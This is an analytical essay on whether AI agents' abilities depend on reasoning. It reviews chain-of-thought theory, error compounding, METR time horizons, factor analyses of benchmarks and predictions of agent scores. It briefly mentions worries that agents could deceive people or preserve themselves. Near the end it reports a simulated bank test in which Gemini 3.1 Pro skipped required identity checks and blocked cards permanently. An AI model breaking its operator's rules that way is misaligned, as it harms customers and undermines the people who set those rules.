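*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why writing out intermediate steps helps. Each token the model writes is added to its input and processed by the layers again, so a five-layer transformer that writes a hundred tokens can perform up to about five hundred layers of computation in sequence. Feng, Zhang and colleagues prove that five layers are enough to evaluate long arithmetic expressions if the model writes out its working. Without the working, no fixed number of layers is enough unless the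 network becomes impractically large. In their experiments, transformers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60% on such tasks. Transformers trained on worked solutions could solve them, and could also solve longer problems than those they were trained on.

An agent can also get the benefit of explicit thinking from its actions. An agent that isn't allowed to think can still write the ball's position to a file after each rearrangement and read it back before the next. The harness puts the result of each action into the model's next input, which is the same loop that makes explicit thinking work. The action has to be able to record the information, so writing a note works but clicking a "next" button doesn't. Sometimes the environment does the computing, as when a coding agent runs a test instead of reasoning about whether the code will pass.

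So an experimenter who stops an agent from thinking but lets it write files hasn't taken away its ability to compute step by step.

For very long problems, notes stored outside the model may work better than a chain of thought. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer with fixed numerical precision. However much this transformer writes, it can't do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length. On a long enough input, rounding errors make different positions in the text look the same, and the attention the model pays to a single token can round down to zero. But an agent that combines such transformers with a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation that a computer can, because it can work on a short piece at a time.

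How much a tool adds to what a model can compute seems to depend on the tool's memory. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) covers recurrent models, an alternative to transformers with a fixed amount of internal memory. Tools with fixed memory add almost nothing to what these models can compute, but one very simple tool with unlimited memory lets them compute anything a computer can.

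All these results are about what a model could compute with the right weights. Training may not find those weights, and a model with room for a thousand steps of working can write nonsense at every step. The theorems still weaken one argument that agentic capability depends on reasoning capability, because they show that an agent can do long computations without explicit thinking if it has somewhere to write.

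### Small errors on long tasks

More steps also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent with a 99% success rate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. A difference that is hard to notice in a single step therefore lets an agent do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

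A small improvement in reasoning could therefore produce a large improvement in agentic capability, but only if bad reasoning causes most of the errors. Suppose the 99% agent makes a wrong inference on 0.6% of its steps and loses track of the task on 0.4%. Perfect reasoning would get it from 69 steps to about 173. To get any further, it would have to lose track of the task less often, because the conjunctive model of success applies at every step.

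Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this arithmetic to METR's data. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the time horizon *h* is its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If a user needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time, the longest suitable task is about a third of *h*, and for 99% it is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering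 from mistakes.

People did better than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that the data mixed people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

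An agent that can repair its mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If it makes mistakes on a fraction *e* of its steps and repairs a fraction *c* of them, only *e*(1 − *c*) of its steps are fatal. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of its steps and repairs nine in ten of them does as well as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. Both have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. If each repair takes five extra steps, repairs lengthen the task by only about 5%.

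Recovering from a mistake depends partly on reasoning, since the agent has to work out what went wrong. But it first has to notice the mistake, and a good set of tests can reveal many mistakes. The agent that fixed the invoicing program learned from a failing test that it had broken the tax calculation. An agent can't recover money sent to a fraudster, however, so it has to get irreversible steps such as payments right the first time.

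If agents often recovered, or if most of the danger came early, the risk of failure might fall as a task went on. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that it does fall, and gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had convinced him. It used a more flexible curve,

P(success) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

where *s* sets the timescale. When *k* = 1 this is the half-life model, and when *k* is below 1 the risk falls over time. The best estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

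But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like this can't show that the risk falls within a task. Each task in METR's data has only one length, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. An agent would fail 25% of the 10-minute tasks. But its success rate would be less than 1% lower on 110-minute tasks than on 100-minute tasks, because it would already fail nearly all the 100-minute tasks with the shorter half-life. The risk would appear to fall steeply even though it was constant within every task.

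In METR's repeated runs of agents on the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as an agent works through a task, and some evidence that it rises for several of the strongest models. This interpretation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task.

Zhao showed that this kind of assumption can fail. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, did a chain of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. With a chain of 24 steps, it got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the question. In a later experiment, Zhao started the model at step 25 with the correct intermediate result, and its error rate returned to that of a short chain. The model had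 no tools, so this did not test agents, but it shows that a model can be capable of the reasoning a step requires and still get that step wrong in a longer task.

### Reasoning as a kind of action

Long calculations require a model to keep track of its progress and detect its own mistakes, which are agentic skills too. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen extends this idea to all problems, arguing that they are really reinforcement-learning problems. Branwen therefore predicts that "tool AIs", which only compute answers for people to act on, will be less intelligent as well as less useful than "agent AIs", which act on their own. Choosing what to compute is itself a kind of action. Someone trying to prove a theorem, for example, has to decide which approach to try and when to give up on it, and gets better at this by seeing which choices work.

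Reasoning models fit this description well, since they learn by reinforcement which thoughts are worth pursuing. But Yao noted that thoughts change nothing in the outside world, so a mathematician who abandons an approach loses only the time spent on it. A model could become very good at directing its own thoughts and still be bad at dealing with a customer who keeps changing their mind. Pretraining also poses a problem for Branwen's claim, because a base model learns a great deal from a fixed collection of text without choosing any of it.

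Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes that developers can build a strong reasoner that isn't an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but pursue no goals in it. They worry that AI agents could deceive people or act to preserve themselves. A Scientist AI could help with research and act as a guardrail for agents that other people build.

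Branwen's argument doesn't rule this out. A Scientist AI could choose its own computations as long as it did so only to make its answers more accurate. It would be at a disadvantage on questions that require a new experiment, but a person could run the experiment for it.

A good enough reasoner with a good enough world model would also be easy to turn into an agent. A harness could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and report the result. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out a good course of action for any well-defined goal. So in principle, a developer would need nothing more to build an agent, which is an even stronger claim than Altman's.

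In practice, nobody can compute the results of every possible plan, and a model that predicts one step accurately may be badly wrong after a hundred. Checking the result of each action would stop errors from building up, but only if the system noticed when something had gone wrong and knew how to recover. A system could answer every exam question correctly without having to use either skill.

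## How many separate abilities benchmark scores reveal

If reasoning and acting are separate abilities, some models should score much better on tests of one than on tests of the other. AI researchers have looked for separate abilities using methods psychologists developed for people's test scores. They have mostly found one dominant ability behind nearly all the tests, plus weaker patterns that sometimes set agentic tests apart. Finding a dominant ability isn't good evidence that agency depends on reasoning.

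### Finding abilities in a table of scores

Suppose a company releases four models, A to D, and tests each one on two reasoning tests and two agentic tests. These percentages are invented:

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Software repair | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 30 | 35 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 90 | 95 |

Principal component analysis summarizes such a table in as few numbers per model as possible. It subtracts each test's average score, leaving only the differences between models. The first component is the weighted sum of the resulting scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

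Here the first component weights all four tests equally, so it amounts to a model's average score, which rises by exactly 20 points with each release. It accounts for 83% of the variance in the table. The second component adds the agentic tests and subtracts the reasoning tests, and it accounts for the other 17%.

The company improved only reasoning between A and B, and only agentic skills between C and D. Because both rose over the four releases, someone who saw only the 83% might conclude that the company had been improving a single general ability.

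A reasoning level and an agentic level for each model would describe the table just as exactly as an average and a tilt toward agentic tests. Statisticians call switching between these descriptions a rotation, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which one is right.

Factor analysis is similar but assumes that each score also contains something particular to the test, such as confusing instructions. With one factor,

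score on test *i* = λ*ᵢ* × factor + error

If the scores are standardized, the loading λ*ᵢ* is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis has no error term, so it treats every quirk of a test as part of some ability.

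With either method, researchers have to decide how many components or factors to keep. They often use parallel analysis, in which they generate tables of random numbers the same size as the score table and keep only the components or factors that are larger than those from the random tables.

### One dominant factor

The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so models' ranking on a mathematics test predicts their ranking on a coding test nearly as well as on another mathematics test. Agentic tests didn't have their own category. Some pairs of benchmarks may have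 had as few as five models in common, and with that few, two unrelated tests will show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Since benchmarks agree so well, Epoch combines them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and fits

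expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

A factor analysis that included agentic tests also found a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis did not support keeping a second.

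| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| Terminal-Bench | Agents working from a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| A version of tau-bench | Agents in customer service | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 0.768 | 59% |

The general factor explains the agentic tests less well than it explains GPQA Diamond. This is weak evidence for a separate agentic ability, because the factor explains Humanity's Last Exam, a test of knowledge and reasoning, least well of all. The analysis could still have missed such an ability, since only two of the ten benchmarks were clearly agentic and factor analysis usually needs at least three tests of an ability to identify it reliably.

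The general factor may be strong partly because the benchmarks resemble one another. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models picture puzzles of the kind psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning. Scores on these had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, though ten models are too few to make much of that number.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, put a number on how many different things a set of tests measures. If the components have shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on of the variance, then

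effective dimensionality = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

The formula gives 1 for six tests that all rank models the same way and 6 for six unrelated tests. For a public leaderboard with six tests and 4,576 openly available models, it gives 1.7. For the invented table above, it gives about 1.4, even though two abilities produced it. So a low number can mean either that there is only one ability or that several abilities rose together.

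When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by overall score, the dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They think the strongest models varied more because their developers had emphasized different things, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions.

### Signs of a separate agentic ability

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham found a similar difference in emphasis between companies. He applied principal component analysis to the scores behind Epoch's index, using benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weights to all of its main benchmarks, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23.

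The second component was much weaker, and parallel analysis found it only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they did well at office work in a simulated company, operating a computer and building factories in the video game Factorio, and lower if they did well at video, visual prediction and advanced mathematics. Burnham thought it looked like being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said "it's Claude", and the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

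The lowest-ranked models included both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, a far weaker model. GPT-5 was a good agent by 2025 standards, so its low rank means only that its agentic scores were low for a model with its general capability.

Newer models show a related pattern. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as its general index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is as good at mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 160. That five-point difference is large, since five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch launched the index.

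According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude models did better at software engineering than their general index predicted, and Claude models tended to do worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both came within a point of their general index.

This is modest evidence that developers can improve the two separately. But the general index is a kind of average, so a model that is unusually good at software engineering will tend to score below its index elsewhere, even if its developer didn't neglect mathematics. Software engineering also takes a lot of reasoning, so Claude's profile shows that a model's skill at mathematics and at software can differ, which is a narrower finding than a split between reasoning and agentic capability.

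*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found two clusters beneath an even stronger general factor, which explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five tests. With the general factor removed, scores on hard mathematics and GPQA still rose and fell together, as did scores on school arithmetic and writing short programs. The paper calls these clusters reasoning and execution. High leftover scores in one cluster went with low leftover scores in the other, with correlations as strong as −0.80. Some of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself, because the amounts left after subtracting an average must sum to zero. In the invented table, the leftover reasoning and agentic scores have a correlation of exactly −1. "Execution" here also has little to do with carrying out a long task, since writing a short program in one go isn't agentic work.

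In August 2026 researchers took a more direct approach by extending Epoch's index from one ability to four. In their statistical model, strength in one ability could make up for weakness in another, and each benchmark could draw on the four abilities to different degrees. The test-takers included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The fitted abilities were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability, and skill at older question-and-answer tests. Agentic capability was measured mainly by benchmarks with long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro. The four-ability model predicted held-back scores much better than a one-ability model did.

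That is the clearest statistical sign so far that agentic capability is partly separate from scientific reasoning. But the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs of the same analysis found different sets of abilities until the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on agentic capability. Including people among the test-takers may also have helped to separate the abilities, because people easily solve puzzles that many models fail but do badly on doctorate-level science outside their field.

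The researchers also tried a conjunctive version, in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure never converged on an answer. A compromise between the two versions converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results are weak evidence that abilities compensate for one another, since six scores per test-taker may be too few to fit the more complicated formula.

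A model's total score on a benchmark is weak evidence of how many abilities the benchmark requires, because it doesn't show which questions the model failed. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) used the answers to individual questions in ACPBench Hard, a test of planning, to compare statistical models with different numbers of abilities and different ways of combining them. A conjunctive model with two abilities fitted best. So on at least one test that matters for agents, strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another. Models answer questions about plans in this test but don't carry them out, though, so both abilities could be kinds of reasoning.

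### Why a general factor can't show dependence

Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age, which makes age a confounder. Release date is a similar confounder for AI models. Newer models tend to be trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, so they tend to be better at everything.

Suppose a model's reasoning is *T* + *U* and its agentic capability is *T* + *V*. *T* is general progress by the time of its release, and *U* and *V* are unrelated strengths of that particular model. If *U* and *V* vary equally,

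correlation = var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*U*))

If general progress has three times the variance of each particular strength, the correlation is 0.75, about what Epoch found, and one component accounts for 88% of the variance in the two abilities. Yet raising *U*, the strength particular to reasoning, would improve reasoning without improving agentic ability.

By the same formula, the correlation depends on which models researchers compare. Among models released within a few months of each other, *T* might have only half the variance of *U*, which would lower the correlation to 0.33. Epoch AI warns that its own figures depend on the choice of models in this way. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index also rises steadily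 over time, although its calculation uses no information about dates or computing power.

Release date can look like a separate ability in benchmark scores. Sha and Zhao examined which problems in SWE-bench Verified each of 134 agents had solved. The largest component was overall success. The next largest separated pre-2025 agents from later ones almost perfectly. They attribute this split to a change in how agents navigate a repository.

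*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* subtracted a steady trend over time from its scores, and every correlation among the tests was still positive, so release date doesn't fully explain the correlations. Model size may also contribute, because when a company releases a large model and a small one on the same day, the large one usually scores higher on every test.

Kearns examined the effect of model size, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Subtracting the effect of size lowered the average correlation between puzzle scores from 0.64 to 0.48. A single general factor had accounted for 72% of the shared variance, but a new statistical model that adjusted for size produced three factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the general factor mostly reflected size.

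That conclusion goes too far. The new model also used a logistic curve to relate abilities to scores, and the curve without any information about size produced nearly the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. The result does show that the apparent number of abilities can depend on how the scores are scaled.

The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Across the 4,576 models on the public leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Differences in model size explain much of the reversal, but the correlation within the subset stayed negative after Sha and Zhao controlled for size. Both tests measure reasoning, so the negative correlations that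 *APTBench* (2025) reports between reasoning and agentic tests don't prove that the two abilities are unrelated.

Developers' choices are harder to control for than a model's release date or size. Google launched Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks, and a company that wants to lead on all nineteen will train for all of them. A company with more money, better data or more skilled researchers will also tend to improve faster on each one. This would produce a general factor even in Burnham's "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate.

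Missing scores add to the problem. Burnham estimated each one from the five most similar models. This method is reasonable, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks will have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to identify causal links between abilities, not just correlations, by studying more than 1,500 models from the same leaderboard. Because developers often make many models from one base model, the researchers controlled for the base model as a confounder. They inferred that general problem-solving improves instruction-following, which in turn improves mathematical reasoning.

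The leaderboard had no agentic tests. If it had included them, such a method might have shown a causal link from reasoning to agency, or the reverse. The method also assumes that scores are weighted sums of a few abilities, which would be wrong for any test that requires two abilities at once. Controlling for the base model doesn't remove the effect of later training it on mathematics and instructions together.

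Correlation is also the wrong way to test whether agentic capability requires reasoning. Models that reason well but perform poorly as agents would weaken the correlation, even though they are consistent with reasoning being a prerequisite. Better evidence would be an absence of models that perform well as agents but reason poorly. Even that would not be conclusive, because developers who want to sell a general-purpose model have little reason to build one with that profile.

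## Predicting agent performance from tests without tools

Running an agent through a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified can take days and cost thousands of dollars, while a model can answer hundreds of exam questions in minutes. Researchers have therefore tried to predict agentic scores from tests in which a model only answers questions. The accuracy of these predictions bears on whether agentic capability depends on reasoning. If agentic tasks required little beyond what these tests measure, a model's test scores should largely predict its agentic scores.

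### The first forecasts

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made the first broad claim that they do. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from the computing power that went into training it, which companies often keep secret. An observational scaling law uses the test scores of existing models instead. The tests included MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school word problems in mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). Ruan and colleagues reduced each model's scores to three principal components, *S*₁ to *S*₃, and fitted a curve that in simplified form is

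agentic score = σ(β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α)

where σ is the logistic function and the fit sets the β's and α. They fitted it to weaker models and predicted the top tenth, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agentic tasks and GPT-4 on another. The predictions came close, although these models did much better than any the curve had seen. HumanEval carried a lot of weight on both collections, and Ruan and colleagues concluded that programming ability was "driving" agent performance.

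Three predictions about two models are weak evidence, and a fitted curve can't establish the causation that "driving" implies. The models also ranged from early open chatbots such as Vicuna to GPT-4, and such a wide range inflates correlations. All of them came out before o1. Since then, developers have trained many models specifically to act, so two models with equal test scores may have had very different training for agentic work.

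### Base models and the agents they become

In October 2025, *APTBench* compared existing general test scores for the base versions of up to twelve models with the agentic scores of the finished models. Most of the correlations were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, yet it repaired software about as well as two models that scored above 92.

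The narrow range of scores on the general tests explains part of this. Most models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ran from about 20 to over 60. Among models whose test scores vary only a third as much as usual, a correlation of 0.8 drops to about 0.4. With ten models, a true correlation of 0.4 comes out negative about one time in eight. Because the same few models appear in every comparison, a few unusual ones can turn many of the correlations negative at once.

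The researchers then wrote their own questions from the trajectories of successful agents. In one kind, the model reads the first steps of a software repair and picks the best plan for the next step. The wrong options are plans from later in the same repair, which are sensible but premature. In another kind, the model has to write the exact next command. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly and positively with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

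The model doesn't carry out any actions in these questions either, so a test without action can predict agentic scores if its questions are about agentic work. But that doesn't make the questions a pure measure of an underlying ability. Some came from SWE-bench Lite, which is related to the benchmark they predict. Adding agent trajectories to pretraining would also raise both scores. The researchers suspect such training data is why Qwen3-4B averaged 39% on the software questions while SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size, averaged only 24%.

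Several of the same researchers later ran base models directly as agents. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), they gave the base model the first three steps of another agent's trajectory and let it continue the text, while a harness carried out each command. They followed one of their own models through five stages of pretraining. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10% at the end of the second stage to 27% at the end of the third, the first to include agent trajectories. They also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on in the third stage, so the increase can't be attributed to the trajectories alone.

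Over the last third of that stage, agentic success rose by 4.4 points while the average on general tests rose by 0.09. Over the last third of the second stage, when the training data included question-and-answer material but no trajectories, the general average rose by 2.3 points and agentic success by only 0.7. General tests can therefore miss much of a base model's improvement as an agent.

### A hundred chosen questions

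In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) got much better predictions from tests without tools. They studied 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on four agentic benchmarks. They also collected more than 44,000 items from 19 ordinary tests of areas such as knowledge, mathematics, programming, planning and image understanding. For each agentic benchmark, a program chose 100 of these items and fitted a formula to predict a model's benchmark score from its results on them.

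The program chose 100 items without using their content. For each item, it measured how closely the models' results followed their ranking on the agentic benchmark. It ignored the sign of this correlation, so an item could score well if only the best agents got it right or if only the worst did. It chose some items for the strength of their correlation alone, and the rest for combining a strong correlation with a large contribution to the main differences between models across the whole pool.

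To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose the items and fit the formula, and predicted the left-out model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Where most of the 100 items came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions that need web browsing) | 5.8 | 0.79 | Planning (37), following instructions (26) |
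| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | Pictures of web pages (34), picture puzzles (29) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software problems with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | Planning (22), finding code (20), detailed instructions (18) |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 5.1 | 0.89 | Planning (56), pictures of web pages (34) |

On average, the error was 3.8 points and the rank correlation was 0.81. Given two models, the method correctly predicted which was the better agent 84% of the time.

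The small error on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because a standard regression method that Song and colleagues tried for comparison had an error of only 2.8 points there, despite a rank correlation of just 0.15. The models' scores must be so close together that even a poor prediction has a small error. The formula's rank correlation is also fragile. It rose from 0.39 to 0.67 when the researchers refitted the formula on many random resamples of the agentic tasks, which reduces the effect of chance in any one set.

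With 44,000 items to choose from, some may also match agentic scores by chance. If 6 of the 13 models get an item right for reasons unrelated to agency, they could be any of 1,716 possible groups of six. Two of those groups, the six best agents and the six worst, would separate the better agents from the worse ones perfectly. If all 44,000 items were like this, about 50 would look perfect by luck. Hiding a model guards against this, because a lucky item doesn't help predict the score of a model that wasn't used to choose the items. The chosen items therefore carry information about agentic scores.

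It's harder to say what that information is. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are text-only, but about two-thirds of the items chosen to predict it involve images, and only seven involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all of these models already do well on the coding items, while their scores on the image items differ widely. They still read the chosen items as a profile of what each agentic benchmark requires. That is plausible for GAIA, whose tasks come with strict instructions and require planning, but not for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks don't require looking at images. More likely, the image items identify models from companies that are ahead in most areas.

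The method also provides little evidence about reasoning in particular. Song and colleagues label all 19 tests as reasoning tests, so any 100 items the program chooses count as reasoning items. Predictions from 25 items are about as good as those from 100, with a rank correlation of 0.83, as one would expect if the items mostly measure how good a model is overall.

### Banking tasks

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose tests by content and used them to give each of 15 models seven scores. None of the tests require the model to act. The scores measure understanding a request, finding details in a long text, knowledge, combining information from long documents, reasoning, judging whether the model's own answers are right, and following formatting rules. The reasoning score is the average of the model's scores on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's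 Last Exam.

Each model then worked as a customer service agent for a simulated bank in about 97 conversations. An AI system read the trajectories and graded seven operations: interpreting the goal, tracking the state of the task, planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors, and stopping at the right time. It wasn't told which model it was grading or whether the task had succeeded.

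Guo and colleagues predicted each model's average reward from a weighted sum of its scores, using weights fitted only to models from other companies. When they predicted a Claude model's reward, for example, they left all three Claude models out of the fit.

| What the prediction used | Rank correlation with reward | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the other companies' models | – | 8.5 |
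| Seven test scores | 0.42 | 6.9 |
| Seven operation scores | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Both | 0.78 | 4.6 |

The operation scores help predict the reward much more than the test scores, which help only a little. But the comparison favors the operation scores because they come from the same conversations as the reward. For example, an agent that stops too early will get a bad score for stopping and often a bad reward too.

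It's more informative to ask how well the test scores predict each operation. Guo and colleagues measure this by

skill = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Skill was highest for choosing actions (0.44) and planning (0.41), and lowest for recovering from errors (0.18) and stopping (0.15). This fits what Qin and colleagues saw when they compared two base models with their finished versions. After a failed test, the base models made a valid new edit about 30% of the time and the finished ones about 60%. The finished models were also far more likely to submit their work explicitly. The base and finished models ran in different harnesses, so not all of this is due to training. But it does suggest that recovery and stopping depend heavily on the last stages of training, which exam questions may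 reveal little about.

Recovery may be hard to predict because an agent can only show it after making an error, so the grades rest on fewer cases. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two halves, models that recovered better than predicted in one half did not tend to do so in the other (a rank correlation of 0.01). For stopping, the same correlation was 0.65. Models therefore seem to differ consistently in how well they stop, and the test scores mostly fail to predict these differences.

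The overall results are less reliable than the skill figures suggest. Guo and colleagues chose a setting that limits the size of the weights after trying several on all 15 models. When they instead chose it separately for each prediction, using only that prediction's training models, the test scores predicted overall operation grades worse than guessing the average did, with an error of 8.0 points against 5.9. Even with the original setting, the tests identified the weakest agent, MiniMax M3, but couldn't rank the others. The predicted ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with the real one, and the published figures imply that about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing came from MiniMax M3, which had very low scores on two of the seven tests and the worst operation grades.

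### Capability realization gaps

Guo and colleagues define a model's "capability realization gap" as its actual operation grade minus its predicted grade. A positive gap means the model performs better than predicted from its test scores. All three Claude models had positive gaps, of 5 to 8 points overall and about 20 points in recovery for the two strongest. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted grade of all 15 models but the second-lowest actual grade, a gap of −13.7 points.

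These gaps may partly come from having so few models. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the two highest scores for judging their own answers. When the Claude models are left out, Gemini is the clearest example of a model that does this well. It was a poor agent here, so it could lower the prediction for Claude. When the Gemini models are left out, Claude could raise the prediction for Gemini. Something unusual must have affected the prediction for Claude Fable 5, which was below average even though the model had the best or joint-best score on three of the seven tests. The overall gaps ranked similarly in both halves of the tasks, but that doesn't settle whether the small number of models contributed to them, because both halves used the same test scores and the same models.

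A separate experiment supports the claim that Gemini acts worse than expected from its test scores. The researchers saved conversations at a point where the agent had to act and had three models continue from there. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules at least once in 6 of 18 tasks, GLM-5.2 in 3, and Claude Fable 5 in 1. All three had the same history and tools, so the difference came from the models. When a customer reported a stolen card, Gemini always blocked it permanently without the required identity check. Telling it to review the requirements before acting didn't help. The researchers had already looked at some of the saved conversations, so 6 in 18 isn't an estimate of how often Gemini breaks rules in general.

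### Why the results disagree

Scores on selected questions can show small but real differences between models that are easily missed in whole-test scores. If every model gets the same 900 questions right on a test of 1,000, a model that gets 80 of the other 100 right will score only two percentage points higher than one that gets 60 right. Song and colleagues' program removes questions that every model gets right, whereas *APTBench* and Guo and colleagues used whole-test scores.

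The studies also differed in which models they hid. When Song and colleagues hid Claude Opus 4.6, the program could still learn from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eleven of their 14 models had at least one relative among the others. Relatives often share data and training methods, so an item can help predict a model's performance just by distinguishing its family from others. Guo and colleagues removed the whole family, which is closer to predicting a new company's model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may grow for models unlike the ones they used.

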